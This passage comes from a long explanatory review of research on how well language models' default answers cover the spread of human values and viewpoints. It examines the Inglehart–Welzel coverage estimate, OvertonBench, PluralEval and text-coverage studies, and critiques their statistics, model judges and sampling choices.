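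Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest model scores were 0.5 and 0.55. The participant at (0.375, 0.6) is not covered because no model is as traditional as she is, although her self-expression score is high enough. A person at (0.5, 0.7) is covered, and so is a person at (1, 1), even if no model scored that high. The two minimums can also come from different models, so a person near the corner of the rectangle can count as covered even if no single model is close to her on both dimensions. In both these ways, the rule can overstate how well the models cover people's preferences.

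Requiring people to meet the minimum on both dimensions lowers the figure considerably. If people's positions on the two dimensions were unrelated and the minimums were equally strict, about 64 percent of people would meet each one, since 0.64 × 0.64 is about 0.41. A study that used only one dimension would then have reported that models match almost two-thirds of people.

The result is based on people's average positions, so it does not show how often a particular person would like the answer she received. Someone inside the rectangle may still have wanted traditional answers to several of her prompts, and someone outside it may have wanted several secular-rational ones.

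### What a set of four answers contains

Zhang and colleagues' other measure works prompt by prompt. Because preference datasets rarely offer more than four candidates, the researchers drew sets of four answers to each prompt and checked whether at least one answer in each set expressed a given value. Only about 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer, and about 30 percent contained a survival answer. (Zhang and colleagues also give a looser range of 20 to 40 percent for the two values, which fits the survival figure but not the traditional one.)

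Fifteen percent of the sets of four contained at least one traditional answer, which implies that between about 4 and 15 percent of all answers were traditional. The low end assumes that every answer to every prompt had the same chance p of being traditional, so that 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15 and p is about 4 percent. The high end assumes that a model always gave traditional answers to some prompts and never to others, in which case drawing four answers instead of one would make no difference. For survival answers, the same reasoning gives a range of about 9 to 30 percent. By comparison, a model that gave a traditional answer a third of the time on every prompt would include at least one in 80 percent of sets.

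This measure is more directly relevant to training than the 41 percent, because people cannot choose an answer that is missing from the set. In about 85 of 100 sets, nobody could have shown a preference for a traditional answer. Recruiting more people who want traditional answers would not help, because they would choose from the same sets. Zhang and colleagues obtained more varied sets by having a model write the candidates together and make them differ, a form of negatively correlated sampling.

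The measure does not depend on a minimum score, so one unusual model or run cannot change it much, but it relies on a model judge to recognise each value. The participants did not write answers to the 60 prompts, so the figures do not show how often four people answering the same prompt would have produced a traditional answer.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

Zhang and colleagues compared the models' scores at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.1 and 1, and found that a higher temperature did not steadily widen the range of values. At 0 they needed only one run per model, since further runs would repeat the first.

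The formula for temperature suggests one reason. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 99 percent chance of opening its reply to the procrastinating user with a friendly yes and a 1 percent chance of opening with a call to get back to work. At a temperature of τ, these odds of 99 to 1 become 99^(1/τ) to 1, so at 0.1 the call to get back to work almost never occurs. Raising the temperature to 1 brings its chance to only 1 percent, so someone who draws four answers will rarely see it. At the higher temperature, the many near-equivalent ways of saying yes are also much more evenly mixed, so the wording varies more while the values stay the same.

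A temperature of 2 would raise the chance of the stern opening to about 9 percent. It would also make unlikely words more common throughout the rest of the answer, which tends to damage the text. Zhang and colleagues did not test settings above 1, the usual maximum in preference datasets. Their result therefore applies to the way developers normally collect answers and does not rule out more varied values at higher settings.

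### The age of the models

Zhang and colleagues presented their study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but the models in it date from 2024 and early 2025, including the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first released the study in July 2025. By the time they revised it in February 2026, they had added a second round of data to the accompanying preference dataset, but the evaluation still covered the older models. All the companies involved have since changed both their models and their training methods, and either change could affect default responses.

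Nobody appears to have repeated the survey and evaluation with models released in 2026. The nearest studies use newer models but measure something else. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested whether naming a country in the prompt steers a model's answers closer to those of people who live there. It covered four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. Its human data are survey opinions rather than choices among chatbot answers.

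*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also compares models with respondents to the World Values Survey, but on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. It sorts the respondents into five types, the largest with 37.1 percent of them and the rarest with about 10.5 percent. Countries differ mainly in the proportions of these types, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people in the same country want very different answers. The study concludes that models' values differ from people's, but it uses different dimensions from those behind the 41 percent estimate, and its respondents never saw a chatbot's answer. It is still not known whether newer models would match more or fewer of the 15,000 participants.

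## What the 41 percent shows and what it leaves uncertain

It is tempting to read the 41 percent figure as proof that models fail to represent most people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and say that it suggests a lack of representation for a substantial portion of people. The stronger conclusion needs four premises besides the figure itself:

1. The differences between people's scores reflect stable preferences.
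2. People's scores and models' scores are on the same scale.
3. Models serve a person poorly if her scores are below their lowest scores.
4. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions matter to people when they make everyday requests.

Sampling error is a minor concern by comparison. For a simple random sample of 3,000 people, the margin of error around 41 percent is about 2 percentage points, and for 15,000 people it is less than 1. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the 41 percent refers to the American participants or to all five countries, but the countries' scores were so similar that this may make little difference.

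### Preference or noise

With the default choices left out, few of each participant's 14 or so answers counted towards their scores, especially in the United States. The table shows the share of choices that were the default and about how many answers remained, assuming people chose the default equally often on all types of prompt.

| Country | Chose the default | Answers left, traditional dimension | Answers left, survival dimension |
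|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Italy | 53% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| France | 51% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| India | 35% | 3.9 | 5.2 |

An average American's position on the map therefore depends on five or six choices. With so few choices, people's scores would differ widely by chance even if nobody had any preference.

Suppose that every participant has three usable answers on each dimension and picks at random among the options coded 0, 0.5 and 1. There are 27 equally likely sequences of three choices. Seven of them average exactly 0.5 and ten average more, so the chance of scoring at least 0.5 on one dimension is 17/27, or 63 percent. If the lowest model score were 0.5 on both dimensions, the share of people who counted as covered would be

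(17/27)² ≈ 0.40

If nobody had chosen the default, people would have had about seven usable answers per dimension. With seven, the share would be (1,290/2,187)², or about 35 percent, so people choosing at random could have produced a figure very close to the study's.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are evenly split between the dimensions, that the choices are independent and that the cut-off is exactly 0.5. The even split makes little difference, since two usable answers on one dimension and three on the other would give 42 percent. The cut-off matters much more because an average of three choices can only move in steps of one sixth. Raising both minimums from 0.50 to 0.51 would exclude everyone who scored exactly 0.5 and reduce coverage to (10/27)², or 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues plot the models' scores but do not state the two minimums. The closeness of 40 to 41 is therefore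 no evidence that people chose at random. The calculation does show that the 41 percent figure alone is not enough to distinguish preference from noise.

The general shape of the scores, with a peak near the balanced position and many people in each quadrant, doesn't distinguish real preferences from random choices either. Random choices would also produce a peak in the middle, and with three answers per dimension they would put about 14 percent of people clearly inside each quadrant.

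Noise could make the estimate too low or too high. If people chose at random, their averages over thousands of prompts would all approach 0.5, the centre of the map. Coverage would then be 100 percent if both of the models' minimums were slightly below the centre, and zero if either was slightly above it.

Scores can also differ because people saw different prompts. For a prompt about changing a flat tyre, the survival answer gives a step-by-step guide, while the self-expression answer describes changing a tyre as something that can be meditative. For a request for keyboard shortcuts, only the survival answer, out of the three labelled answers, names any. A participant who drew several prompts like these would probably get a low self-expression score. Someone who drew other prompts might get a high one, even if the two would have agreed about every prompt in the survey.

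A good test would be to check whether one half of a person's choices predicts the other half. A researcher would first subtract the average choice on each prompt, so that drawing different prompts no longer mattered. She would then split each person's choices on a dimension into two random halves and correlate the halves across people. If people chose at random, the correlation r would be about zero. If they had stable preferences, it would be positive, and the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, would estimate how reliable the full score is:

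Reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

For example, a correlation of 0.2 would give a reliability of 0.33, meaning that a third of the variation in scores would come from lasting differences between people and the rest from chance. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test, although their survey data would allow it.

A cruder check compares countries. The spread of averages of n random choices shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Americans had fewer usable answers on the traditional dimension than Indians, so if the scores were pure noise, American scores should be about 30 percent more spread out. Zhang and colleagues describe the countries' distributions as strongly similar, but they don't report a measure of spread that would test this.

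Some of the variation is probably real. In the exploratory study, participants also wrote the answers they wanted, and the two dimensions helped to distinguish what different people wrote. The two halves of a person's choices are probably at least somewhat correlated. But if the correlation is weak, many people landed inside or outside the models' region by chance.

### Comparing people with models

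People's scores come from choices among prepared answers that were far apart, while the judge only decided which side of the balanced answer each model answer fell on.

Suppose a model always writes answers that lean slightly secular-rational, which would be about 0.6 on the scale for people. A judge that made no mistakes would still score every one of them 1. A person who wants exactly these answers would pick the balanced answer every time, because it is the closest of the prepared ones, and would score 0.5. If every model were like this one, she would count as uncovered even though they all give her what she wants.

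The length of the answers could also affect the scores. The prepared answers were two or three sentences long, but the models had no length limit. One prompt asks for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. The balanced answer has three sentences, while the English answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has a title and six long sentences. It praises Wikipedia for its inclusivity and its value for civic engagement, and mentions concerns about accuracy and bias. A longer answer gives the judge more phrases to take as signs of a value. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the scores. The researchers tested the judge on pairs of short answers, so its accuracy on that test is weak evidence about the effect of length.

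Zhang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by asking the models for two or three sentences, as they did when preparing the default response. But then the models would not have answered as they do for ordinary users, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

The judge's instructions may also have caused problems because they included no option for cases where neither answer had much to do with the dimension. An ordinary explanation of how to change a tyre has little to do with either survival or self-expression values, but it would still normally receive a 0 or a 1. For their later training experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the judge declare a tie if the dimension was irrelevant or the answers were equal on it. They made the change because those experiments compared model answers with one another, which made close pairs more likely.

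On 120 hand-labelled pairs of answers to prompts from the PRISM dataset, the revised judge was about 86 percent accurate on the traditional dimension and 78 percent on the survival dimension. The original judge had done better on the survival dimension when it compared the prepared survey answers. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the second included ties, but they suggest that a judge that is accurate on one set of answers may be less accurate on another.

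Perhaps the biggest difference is the number of answers in each score. A model's score averages 18 or 24 answers, depending on the dimension, while an American's averages two or three. Averages vary much more when they include so few answers, so people would look more varied than models even if they had identical tendencies.

A model that gives a secular-rational answer three times out of four would almost never score below 0.5 over 18 prompts, but over three prompts the same model would do so in about 16 percent of runs. This could greatly affect the coverage estimate, which uses the lowest score from any of the 420 runs. If all 21 models behaved like this one and each run had only three prompts, at least one run would almost certainly score 0, and everyone would then count as covered on that dimension.

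A fairer comparison would score each model run on as many randomly drawn prompts as a typical person's score uses. It would also compare the whole distributions of model and human scores, because a minimum keeps falling as researchers add runs. The study already collected the data needed for both changes.

The models' scores centre on the secular-rational and self-expressive side, while people's scores centre near the balanced position. The unequal number of prompts cannot explain this difference, because scoring models on fewer prompts would not change their average, but the judge's all-or-nothing scoring might exaggerate it. Only about 15 percent of sets of four model answers contained a traditional one. This result does not depend on the human scores, so it is stronger evidence that models rarely give traditional answers than the 41 percent figure is.

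### People who preferred the default

Participants in every country chose Llama's default response more often than the 25 percent expected from picking at random among four answers. In the United States, Italy and France, they chose it more often than the other three answers combined. One would expect people to avoid the default if ordinary model answers like this served most of them poorly.

Leaving these choices out means that a person's score reflects only the prompts on which she chose something other than the default. Suppose an American participant saw six traditional prompts and eight survival prompts. On the traditional prompts, she chose the default four times and the traditional answer twice, for a score of 0. On the survival prompts, she chose the default five times, the balanced answer twice and the survival answer once, for a score of about 0.33. These scores would make her count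 as uncovered, even though on nine of the 14 prompts she preferred an ordinary model answer to three alternatives that the researchers had picked for their variety.

A participant who chose the default on every prompt for a dimension would have no score on it. If each American independently chose the default 61 percent of the time, about 5 percent would have done so on all six traditional prompts and about 2 percent on all eight survival prompts. The shares would be higher if some people liked the default much more than others did. Current models may serve participants without a score best, so leaving them out could make coverage look lower. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases.

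Zhang and colleagues repeated the human analysis with the default choices included. People's scores shifted towards self-expression, but in every country a significant share remained on the survival side. On the other dimension, scores were still balanced between traditional and secular-rational. So the disagreement between people does not depend on excluding the default choices. But they did not recalculate coverage, so it is unclear whether the figure would be much higher than 41 percent.

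Readers cannot easily work it out from the published labels. The paper says the default answers were overwhelmingly self-expressive, but its appendix labels at most five of the 24 default answers to survival prompts "self-expression" and at least seven "balanced". Several others have a label from a different dimension, and some have none. By contrast, at least 13 of the 18 default answers to traditional prompts are labeled "secular-rational".

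These labels suggest that the shift should be larger on the traditional dimension, but the reported shift was on the other one. If Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time on traditional prompts and every such choice counted as 1, their average score would be at least 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with a balanced distribution. The researchers may have scored the default answers differently, or Americans may have chosen them less often on those prompts.

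The default's popularity is poor evidence that people share its secular-rational or self-expression values. On the flat tyre prompt, it was the only answer that explained what to do: loosen the nuts, raise the car with a jack and fit the spare. Someone who picked it may just have wanted instructions. Its popularity still suggests that ordinary model answers often give people what they need.

Someone who chose the default may also have disliked all four answers and picked the least bad. The country averages could hide a minority who rarely chose the default. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether people outside the models' region chose it less often than people inside. A much lower rate outside would support the claim that models serve those people worse, while equal rates would suggest that being outside the region is a poor predictor of how well models serve someone.

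### Values in everyday requests

It is also uncertain how much people's choices reflected the values that the researchers assigned to the answers. For example, a participant might ask for a book similar to George Orwell's *1984*. The survival answer recommends Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, the balanced answer recommends Lois Lowry's *The Giver*, and the self-expression answer recommends Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*. A participant who simply prefers Atwood to Bradbury would receive a lower self-expression score. The default response also recommends Atwood's novel, along with *Brave New World*.

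Other prompts separate people by their values more clearly. One asks how mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, came to be in human cells. The traditional answer describes them as evidence of a divine hand in nature, while the secular-rational answer explains that early cells engulfed bacteria. The choice could well depend on whether someone is religious, although a student who needs the textbook explanation would choose the second answer whatever she believed. This choice counts as much toward a participant's score as a choice between novels.

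Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on something other than the values under study. They also list several limits on how far the results generalise:

- Sixty prompts are few for such a wide range of uses, and they may not represent those uses or other topics.
- The survey considered only four dimensions of values, and including others might have changed how much people disagreed.
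- Participants judged answers to prompts that they had not written, and they might apply different criteria to their own requests.
- The survey covered only five countries and five languages.

Using other people's prompts could bias the result in either direction. Someone who is grieving may care much more about a religious reply than a survey participant imagining grief does. On the other hand, many people use chatbots mainly for tasks where they only want a correct answer. The survey cannot measure how often each case occurs, because the researchers chose the mix of prompts.

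The similarity between countries also raises doubt. The two dimensions come from differences between societies, yet they explained little of the difference between countries in this survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were ordinary and non-political. But if such prompts weaken the differences between countries, they may also weaken how much these values affect individual choices.

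One way to find out would be to ask participants directly about their values. If religious people chose the traditional answers more often than others in the same country, the scores would have a clear connection to the values they are named after. The paper does not report such a comparison. If the connection were weak, the labels "traditional" and "survival" would be misleading, but people could still have stable preferences about chatbot answers that have little to do with their general outlook, and they might still want answers that models rarely give.

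Zhang and colleagues reply that they never meant the two dimensions to describe all human preferences. They chose broad dimensions to show that if the usual ways of collecting model answers miss much of the variation on even these two, they cannot be adequate for the full range. The coverage formula supports part of this argument. Adding a third dimension would give people another minimum to meet, so it could exclude more people but could not include anyone already excluded. If the existing scores are sound, 41 percent is therefore an upper limit on coverage when more dimensions are added to these two. But this does not show that the missing answers matter to people. For example, a model's dinner suggestions could cover a very narrow range on some dimension without disappointing anyone, if nobody cared about that dimension when asking what to have for dinner.

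Their reply to doubts about the judge is more convincing, but it supports a different claim. In the training experiments, the same judge picked the preferred answers and later graded the trained models. The experiments tested whether a model could learn the judge's preferences from a given set of candidate answers, so it did not matter much whether the judge understood traditional values correctly. Training generally worked much better with candidates from negatively correlated sampling than with candidates from temperature sampling. Both used the same judge, so its misunderstanding of the dimensions would not by itself explain the difference.

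The 41 percent estimate lacks this protection because the judge scored only the models. Any bias in the judge would shift the models' scores but not people's.

The claim about preference datasets also depends much less on the human survey, because it doesn't require 59 percent of people to be outside the models' region. Even if only one person in ten reliably wanted traditional answers, a dataset in which 85 percent of the candidate sets contained no such answers would record very little of what those people wanted.

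## Estimates based on viewpoints and on human writing

Several studies estimate coverage by taking what people said or wrote about a particular question, book or object and measuring how much of it also appears in models' answers. They don't place anyone on a scale of values. Their figures are not all directly comparable, because the studies don't all count the same thing.

| Study | Reference set | When an item counts as covered | Model output |
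|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Groups of people who share a viewpoint | The group's average rating of the answer is at least 4 out of 5 | One answer per question |
| *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* | Distinct opinions in a Reddit discussion | A model judge finds the opinion in the reply | One reply listing several opinions |
| Majer and colleagues | Topics in book reviews, and combinations of topics | At least one model review falls into the same group | 100 reviews per book |
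| Yang and colleagues | Individual texts | A model's text is close enough in meaning | 500 to 2,000 texts per task |

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a test called OvertonBench from the judgements of 1,208 Americans, a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the test's 60 questions are political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 come from PRISM and cover topics such as whether soulmates are real and whether piracy is theft.

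Each participant answered three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters and rated how well the answers of eight models represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also marked whether they agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral on at least ten views that other participants had written.

Software identified viewpoints by grouping participants who voted alike. For each question, it chose the number of groups that separated participants most cleanly. The researchers therefore did not have to list the possible positions in advance or ask a language model to sort what people wrote. On average, participants approved of 85 percent of the statements by other members of their group and 49 percent of the statements from outside it. The groups are coherent, but the 49 percent figure suggests that some differ only in nuance.

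On gun control, the votes produced the six viewpoints described earlier. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the answer that covered two of them, scoring 0.33 unweighted and about 0.66 weighted. The other seven models scored zero on both measures because no group's average rating of their answers reached 4. Some participants may still have felt represented by those answers. An answer that every participant rated 3 would also score zero.

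About 60 people judged each question, and they fell into about eight groups on average, so many groups were tiny. In a poster about the study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a question on carbon emissions, with groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. The answer from o4-mini represented only the group of 49, which wanted strict rules. The answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented only the group of 3, which wanted regulation balanced against its economic impact. Each model covered one of the three viewpoints, but weighting by group size gave o4-mini a score of 49/60 (0.82) and Llama 4 Maverick a score of 3/60 (0.05).

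The paper's full results list a fourth viewpoint on the same question, and the published shares imply that only one person held it. Including it lowers the unweighted coverage of both models from 0.33 to 0.25. A viewpoint held by one person can also raise a score. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, but only 6.6 percent of participants held any of the four, which is four people out of about 60, or one per viewpoint. The unweighted score counts each of these viewpoints as much as one held by 49 people.

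### Why the largest group often goes unrepresented

These are the results over all 60 questions, after an adjustment for how hard each question was:

| | Viewpoints (unweighted) | People (weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the eight models | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | – |
| Covering only the largest group | – | 0.524 |
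| Best answers of all eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

Every model covered far more viewpoints than an answer that represented just one per question. But an answer that represented only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. The models must therefore often miss the most common view. On a question about trans rights, for example, 81 percent of participants were in one group, and Llama 3.3 was the only one of the eight models that covered it.

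Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, which would make it harder for a model to reach the threshold. They add that people who hold the same view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

The second point is plausible, but averages are also less noisy in larger groups. Suppose each member of a group independently has a 40 percent chance of rating an answer 5 and otherwise rates it 3. The expected average is 3.8, just below the threshold of 4. A group of one would reach the threshold 40 percent of the time, a group of three 35 percent of the time, and a group of 49 about 8 percent of the time. If the expected average were slightly above 4, small groups would fall short more often than large ones. Noise is therefore an unlikely reason for a majority's average to fall below 4.

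Larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings than smaller ones (a correlation of 0.25), so the models don't generally neglect common views. Instead, their answers may mention the majority's position without putting it strongly enough for its holders to feel mostly represented. An answer that presents several positions at length may leave no one feeling mostly represented.

The scores therefore depend on how represented people must feel to count as covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with lower thresholds, from 3.6 to 3.9, which can only raise coverage. They report how the models' ranking changed but not how much the scores rose. At a typical alternative threshold, about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order, although the top three stayed the same.

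The ranking means little because most of the models scored similarly. On the unweighted measure, only Google's Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average, and it scored lower. The order also depends on the questions. On the political ones, o4-mini came first with 0.36 and DeepSeek V3 last with 0.22. On the others, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.49 and o4-mini second to last with 0.40. The model o4-mini also came first in an earlier pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 participants and 30 political questions.

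To score newer models without another survey, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate the models' answers to the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, all released in 2025. The eight older models scored between 0.22 and 0.36 on the same questions.

These predictions are weak evidence about whether newer models cover more viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human scores, but in each test they replaced the human ratings of only one model with predictions and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Comparing all eight predicted scores directly with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in the judge's predictions but second to last in the human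 ratings.

### The resemblance to 41 percent

The average of 39 percent is close to Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 41 percent only by coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted people. They averaged each person's choices over several prompts and checked whether the result fell within a region set by the lowest scores of 21 models. OvertonBench counts viewpoints on one question at a time and scores a single answer from a single model.

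OvertonBench's figure would be 77 percent instead of 39 if it counted people and pooled all the models, as Zhang and colleagues did. That would still not be comparable with their 41 percent, because OvertonBench participants read the answers and reported how well the answers represented them, while participants in the five-country survey did not judge the 21 models' answers. Both figures also depend on cut-offs that the researchers could reasonably have set elsewhere.

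### Opinions from online discussions

Surveys are expensive, and people have already written down many opinions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduced PluralEval, a method that uses about 1,200 Reddit discussions from forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Software splits each comment into separate opinions, groups the ones that mean the same and summarizes each group. These summaries are the reference set, and a model judge checks which of them a model's reply contains.

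PluralEval's prompt asks for a set number of opinions, such as ten, in a single reply. The test therefore measures what a model can list on request, not what it says by default. A model could do well and still give most users only one point of view.

Even with such a request, coverage dropped after a user revealed a belief, and the models especially left out opposing views. This matters because many people reveal their opinions when they ask a question. Someone who asks whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding usually makes her own view clear as she tells the story. She may get a narrower range of opinions than someone who asks about the same events neutrally, even though she may have more need to hear the other side.

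In another test, models had to pick which of two opinions from the same discussion had received more votes. In one version, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4 percent of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent after a prompt that included a belief. These figures measure accuracy about popularity, not coverage. They suggest that a user's stated belief affects a model's judgement of what others think, as well as which opinions it mentions.

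The peer reviews of *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* include a check of the model judge, which agreed with human raters on 80 percent of 100 pairs of texts. Most of its errors were lenient, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that differed slightly from the crowd's, so the coverage scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers argue that this would not affect comparisons between models, since the judge was lenient towards all of them. That holds only if it was equally lenient towards each, and a model that writes vaguely might gain more from a lenient judge than one that writes precisely.

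One reviewer asked for evidence that people would also judge a higher-scoring reply to be more pluralistic. The researchers answered that raters would first have to know all the views in the crowd, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each participant only has to know her own view.

PluralEval also covers only the opinions of people who chose to post on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. The researchers acknowledge that their results are specific to the platform. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can measure coverage only against the viewpoints its collection method finds. They ask researchers to name the population behind each reference set and to record who judged a view reasonable. A model's score does not fall when it omits a view that is also missing from the Reddit discussion.

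### Single topics and combinations of topics

Book reviews allow a finer comparison, because each reviewer chooses what to discuss. For each of 100 books, Majer and colleagues took 1,500 human reviews, used 1,000 to define the reference set and held back the other 500. The reviews date from 2017 or earlier, before people could have used chatbots to write them.

Their software sorts sentences into topics (the "aspects" mentioned earlier) and gives each review a profile of the topics it contains. Suppose a review has four usable sentences: two about the ending, one about the prose and one about the hero. Its profile is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with zeros for the other topics. Grouping similar profiles produces the five "perspectives".

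Across five models and three prompting methods, coverage was 41 to 98 percent for single topics but only 28 to 52 percent for perspectives. Held-out human reviews covered 4.9 of the five perspectives on average, while the models' reviews covered between 1.4 and 2.5. A model's reviews may together mention the ending, the prose and the hero, but most of them give these topics similar weight, whereas one human reviewer might write only about the ending and another only about the hero.

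Varying the prompt increased topic coverage much more than perspective coverage. Asking Gemini 2.5 to write as a different invented person each time raised its topic coverage from 72 to 98 percent, but its perspective coverage only from 29 to 34 percent. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased both kinds of coverage for every model, though sometimes only slightly.

The topic figures may overstate how many of readers' opinions the models cover, because a single topic can include opposite opinions. One group of sentences contained both "Read this book before you die" and a reader's doubts about why the book was on so many recommended lists. The models' reviews were also much more positive than people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the default reviews from GPT-4.1 mini had an average sentiment of 0.92, compared with 0.03 for human reviews. A model could therefore cover a topic that many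 readers complained about without making any of their complaints.

The perspective figures could be too low for another reason. Majer and colleagues define a profile by the share of sentences on each topic, but they describe their implementation as using counts. With counts, a long review has a different profile from a short one even if the balance of topics is the same. If models' reviews vary less in length than people's, some of the perspectives counted as missing could differ from the models' only in review length.

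### A second human sample as the yardstick

OvertonBench has no human score against which to judge a coverage of 0.39 out of 1, because participants rated only models' answers. A person who stated only her own opinion might represent one viewpoint, which would score about 0.17. By that standard, the models' answers are broad. A skilled mediator who tried to represent everyone might do much better than the models, or might find that no single answer could satisfy six groups at once.

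Yang and colleagues include a human comparison by randomly splitting their human texts in half. One half is the reference set, and they treat the other exactly like a set of model outputs. They do this for three tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, listing ten words as different from one another as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words.

The maximum distance for a match comes from the human texts themselves. After an encoder had turned every text into a point, the researchers measured how far each text in the reference half was from the 15th nearest other text in that half. The median of these distances is the radius ε. A human text h counts as covered if at least one model text m lies in its neighbourhood, which means within ε of it:

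Coverage = (number of human texts h with ‖h − m‖ ≤ ε for some m) / (number of human texts)

With this radius, half of the reference texts have at least 15 others in their neighbourhood. A second human sample of the same size should have about as many texts in each neighbourhood as the first. If the expected number is λ, the chance of finding none is roughly e^(−λ), which is less than one in a million when λ is 15 but 37 percent when λ is 1. The second sample will therefore have texts near almost every reference text in a crowded region, but will have none near many of the isolated ones.

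In all three tasks, the second sample covered about 89 percent of the first. The samples were random halves of the same pool, so the missing 11 percent results from the strict radius and the limited number of texts, not from a real difference in range. A model's coverage should therefore be compared with 89 percent rather than 100. This comparison is also less sensitive to the choice of radius than the raw scores are, because a larger radius makes matching easier for both people and models. Even with a much larger radius, the best model for each task covered only 86 to 93 percent as much as people did.

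The table shows the results at the main setting, averaged over 50 random splits. "Edge" means the 30 percent of human texts farthest from the others, by a score that combines several measures of distance. "Best model" means the best of ten combinations of model and temperature.

| Task | People | Average model | Best model | People, edge | Best model, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
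| Ten different words | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Fan fiction | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

People also cover fewer of the unusual texts, but the models fall much further behind people on these texts than they do overall. On the word task, the best model covered 75 percent as much as people did overall but only 24 percent as much among unusual texts, a difference that an average over all texts hides.

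Generating more texts did not close the gap between model and human coverage. When Yang and colleagues increased both samples of rope uses from 200 to 2,000, the best model's coverage rose from 52 to 70 percent of the human figure, but its coverage at the edge fell from 51 to 41 percent. The model did reach more unusual answers with a larger sample, but the second group of people's coverage of them increased more.

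A text at the edge is unusual by the encoder's measure, but not necessarily valuable or typical of some minority. Matched texts also do not always have the same content. Yang and colleagues asked two people and two language models to judge pairs of texts without knowing which pairs the method had matched. For rope uses, the judges rated 77 percent of the matched human-model pairs as clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of the unmatched pairs. For fan fiction, they rated 52 percent of the matched pairs as clearly similar in theme but only 32 percent as clearly similar in events. The fan fiction estimate of 0.47 is therefore generous if coverage means telling a similar story.

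The human and model stories were also produced differently. Fans wrote theirs for other fans on the website Archive of Our Own, for their own reasons, while each model received the same short request thousands of times. Some of the gap could come from repeating the same prompt. A model might cover more if each request included a character or mood that a fan had chosen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the models from the effect of how they collected the texts with their data.

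All five models are small by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or January 2025. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones in the same family, but this is weak evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable and were trained differently. Yang and colleagues used much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges, but did not measure those models' coverage.

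### What adding more models achieves

Consulting several models can give people a wider range of viewpoints than consulting one, but the gain is limited because models evidently tend to miss the same viewpoints. In OvertonBench, the average model covered 39 percent of viewpoints, and the best answers of all eight models together covered 69 percent. If each model had independently covered a random 39 percent, the eight together would have covered 1 − 0.61⁸, or about 98 percent.

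Even the rise to 69 percent may have little to do with differences between models. The pool has eight answers to each model's one, so eight answers from a single model might have done nearly as well. The pool also gives each group eight chances to reach an average of 4, which favours groups of one or two people, whose average ratings vary most by chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present the pooled figure as a reference point and did not test eight answers from one model.

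Yang and colleagues separated the effect of more models from the effect of more text by replacing the output of a single model with an equally large mixture from all ten combinations of model and temperature. Coverage of fan fiction was 0.54 for the mixture and 0.55 for the best single combination. The mixture was slightly better on the word task, at 0.68 compared with 0.67, and worse on the rope task, at 0.56 compared with 0.62. But it beat the average combination on every task, so it would help someone who didn't know which model to choose.

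They also kept all the texts from every combination, which gave the models ten times as many texts as the human sample. Even so, this pool covered 89 percent as much as the human sample did on the word task, 84 percent as much on the rope task and 79 percent as much for fan fiction. The models' 20,000 stories covered about 69 percent of the human fan fiction, while 2,000 stories by other fans covered 89 percent.

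## How the way preferences are collected changes the result

The way answers are collected affects the results for both people and models. For example, a person can count as covered if she may approve several replies, but not if she has to pick one. A model can select "agree" for a statement when given a list of options, yet write an essay that argues against the same statement.

### What each format reveals

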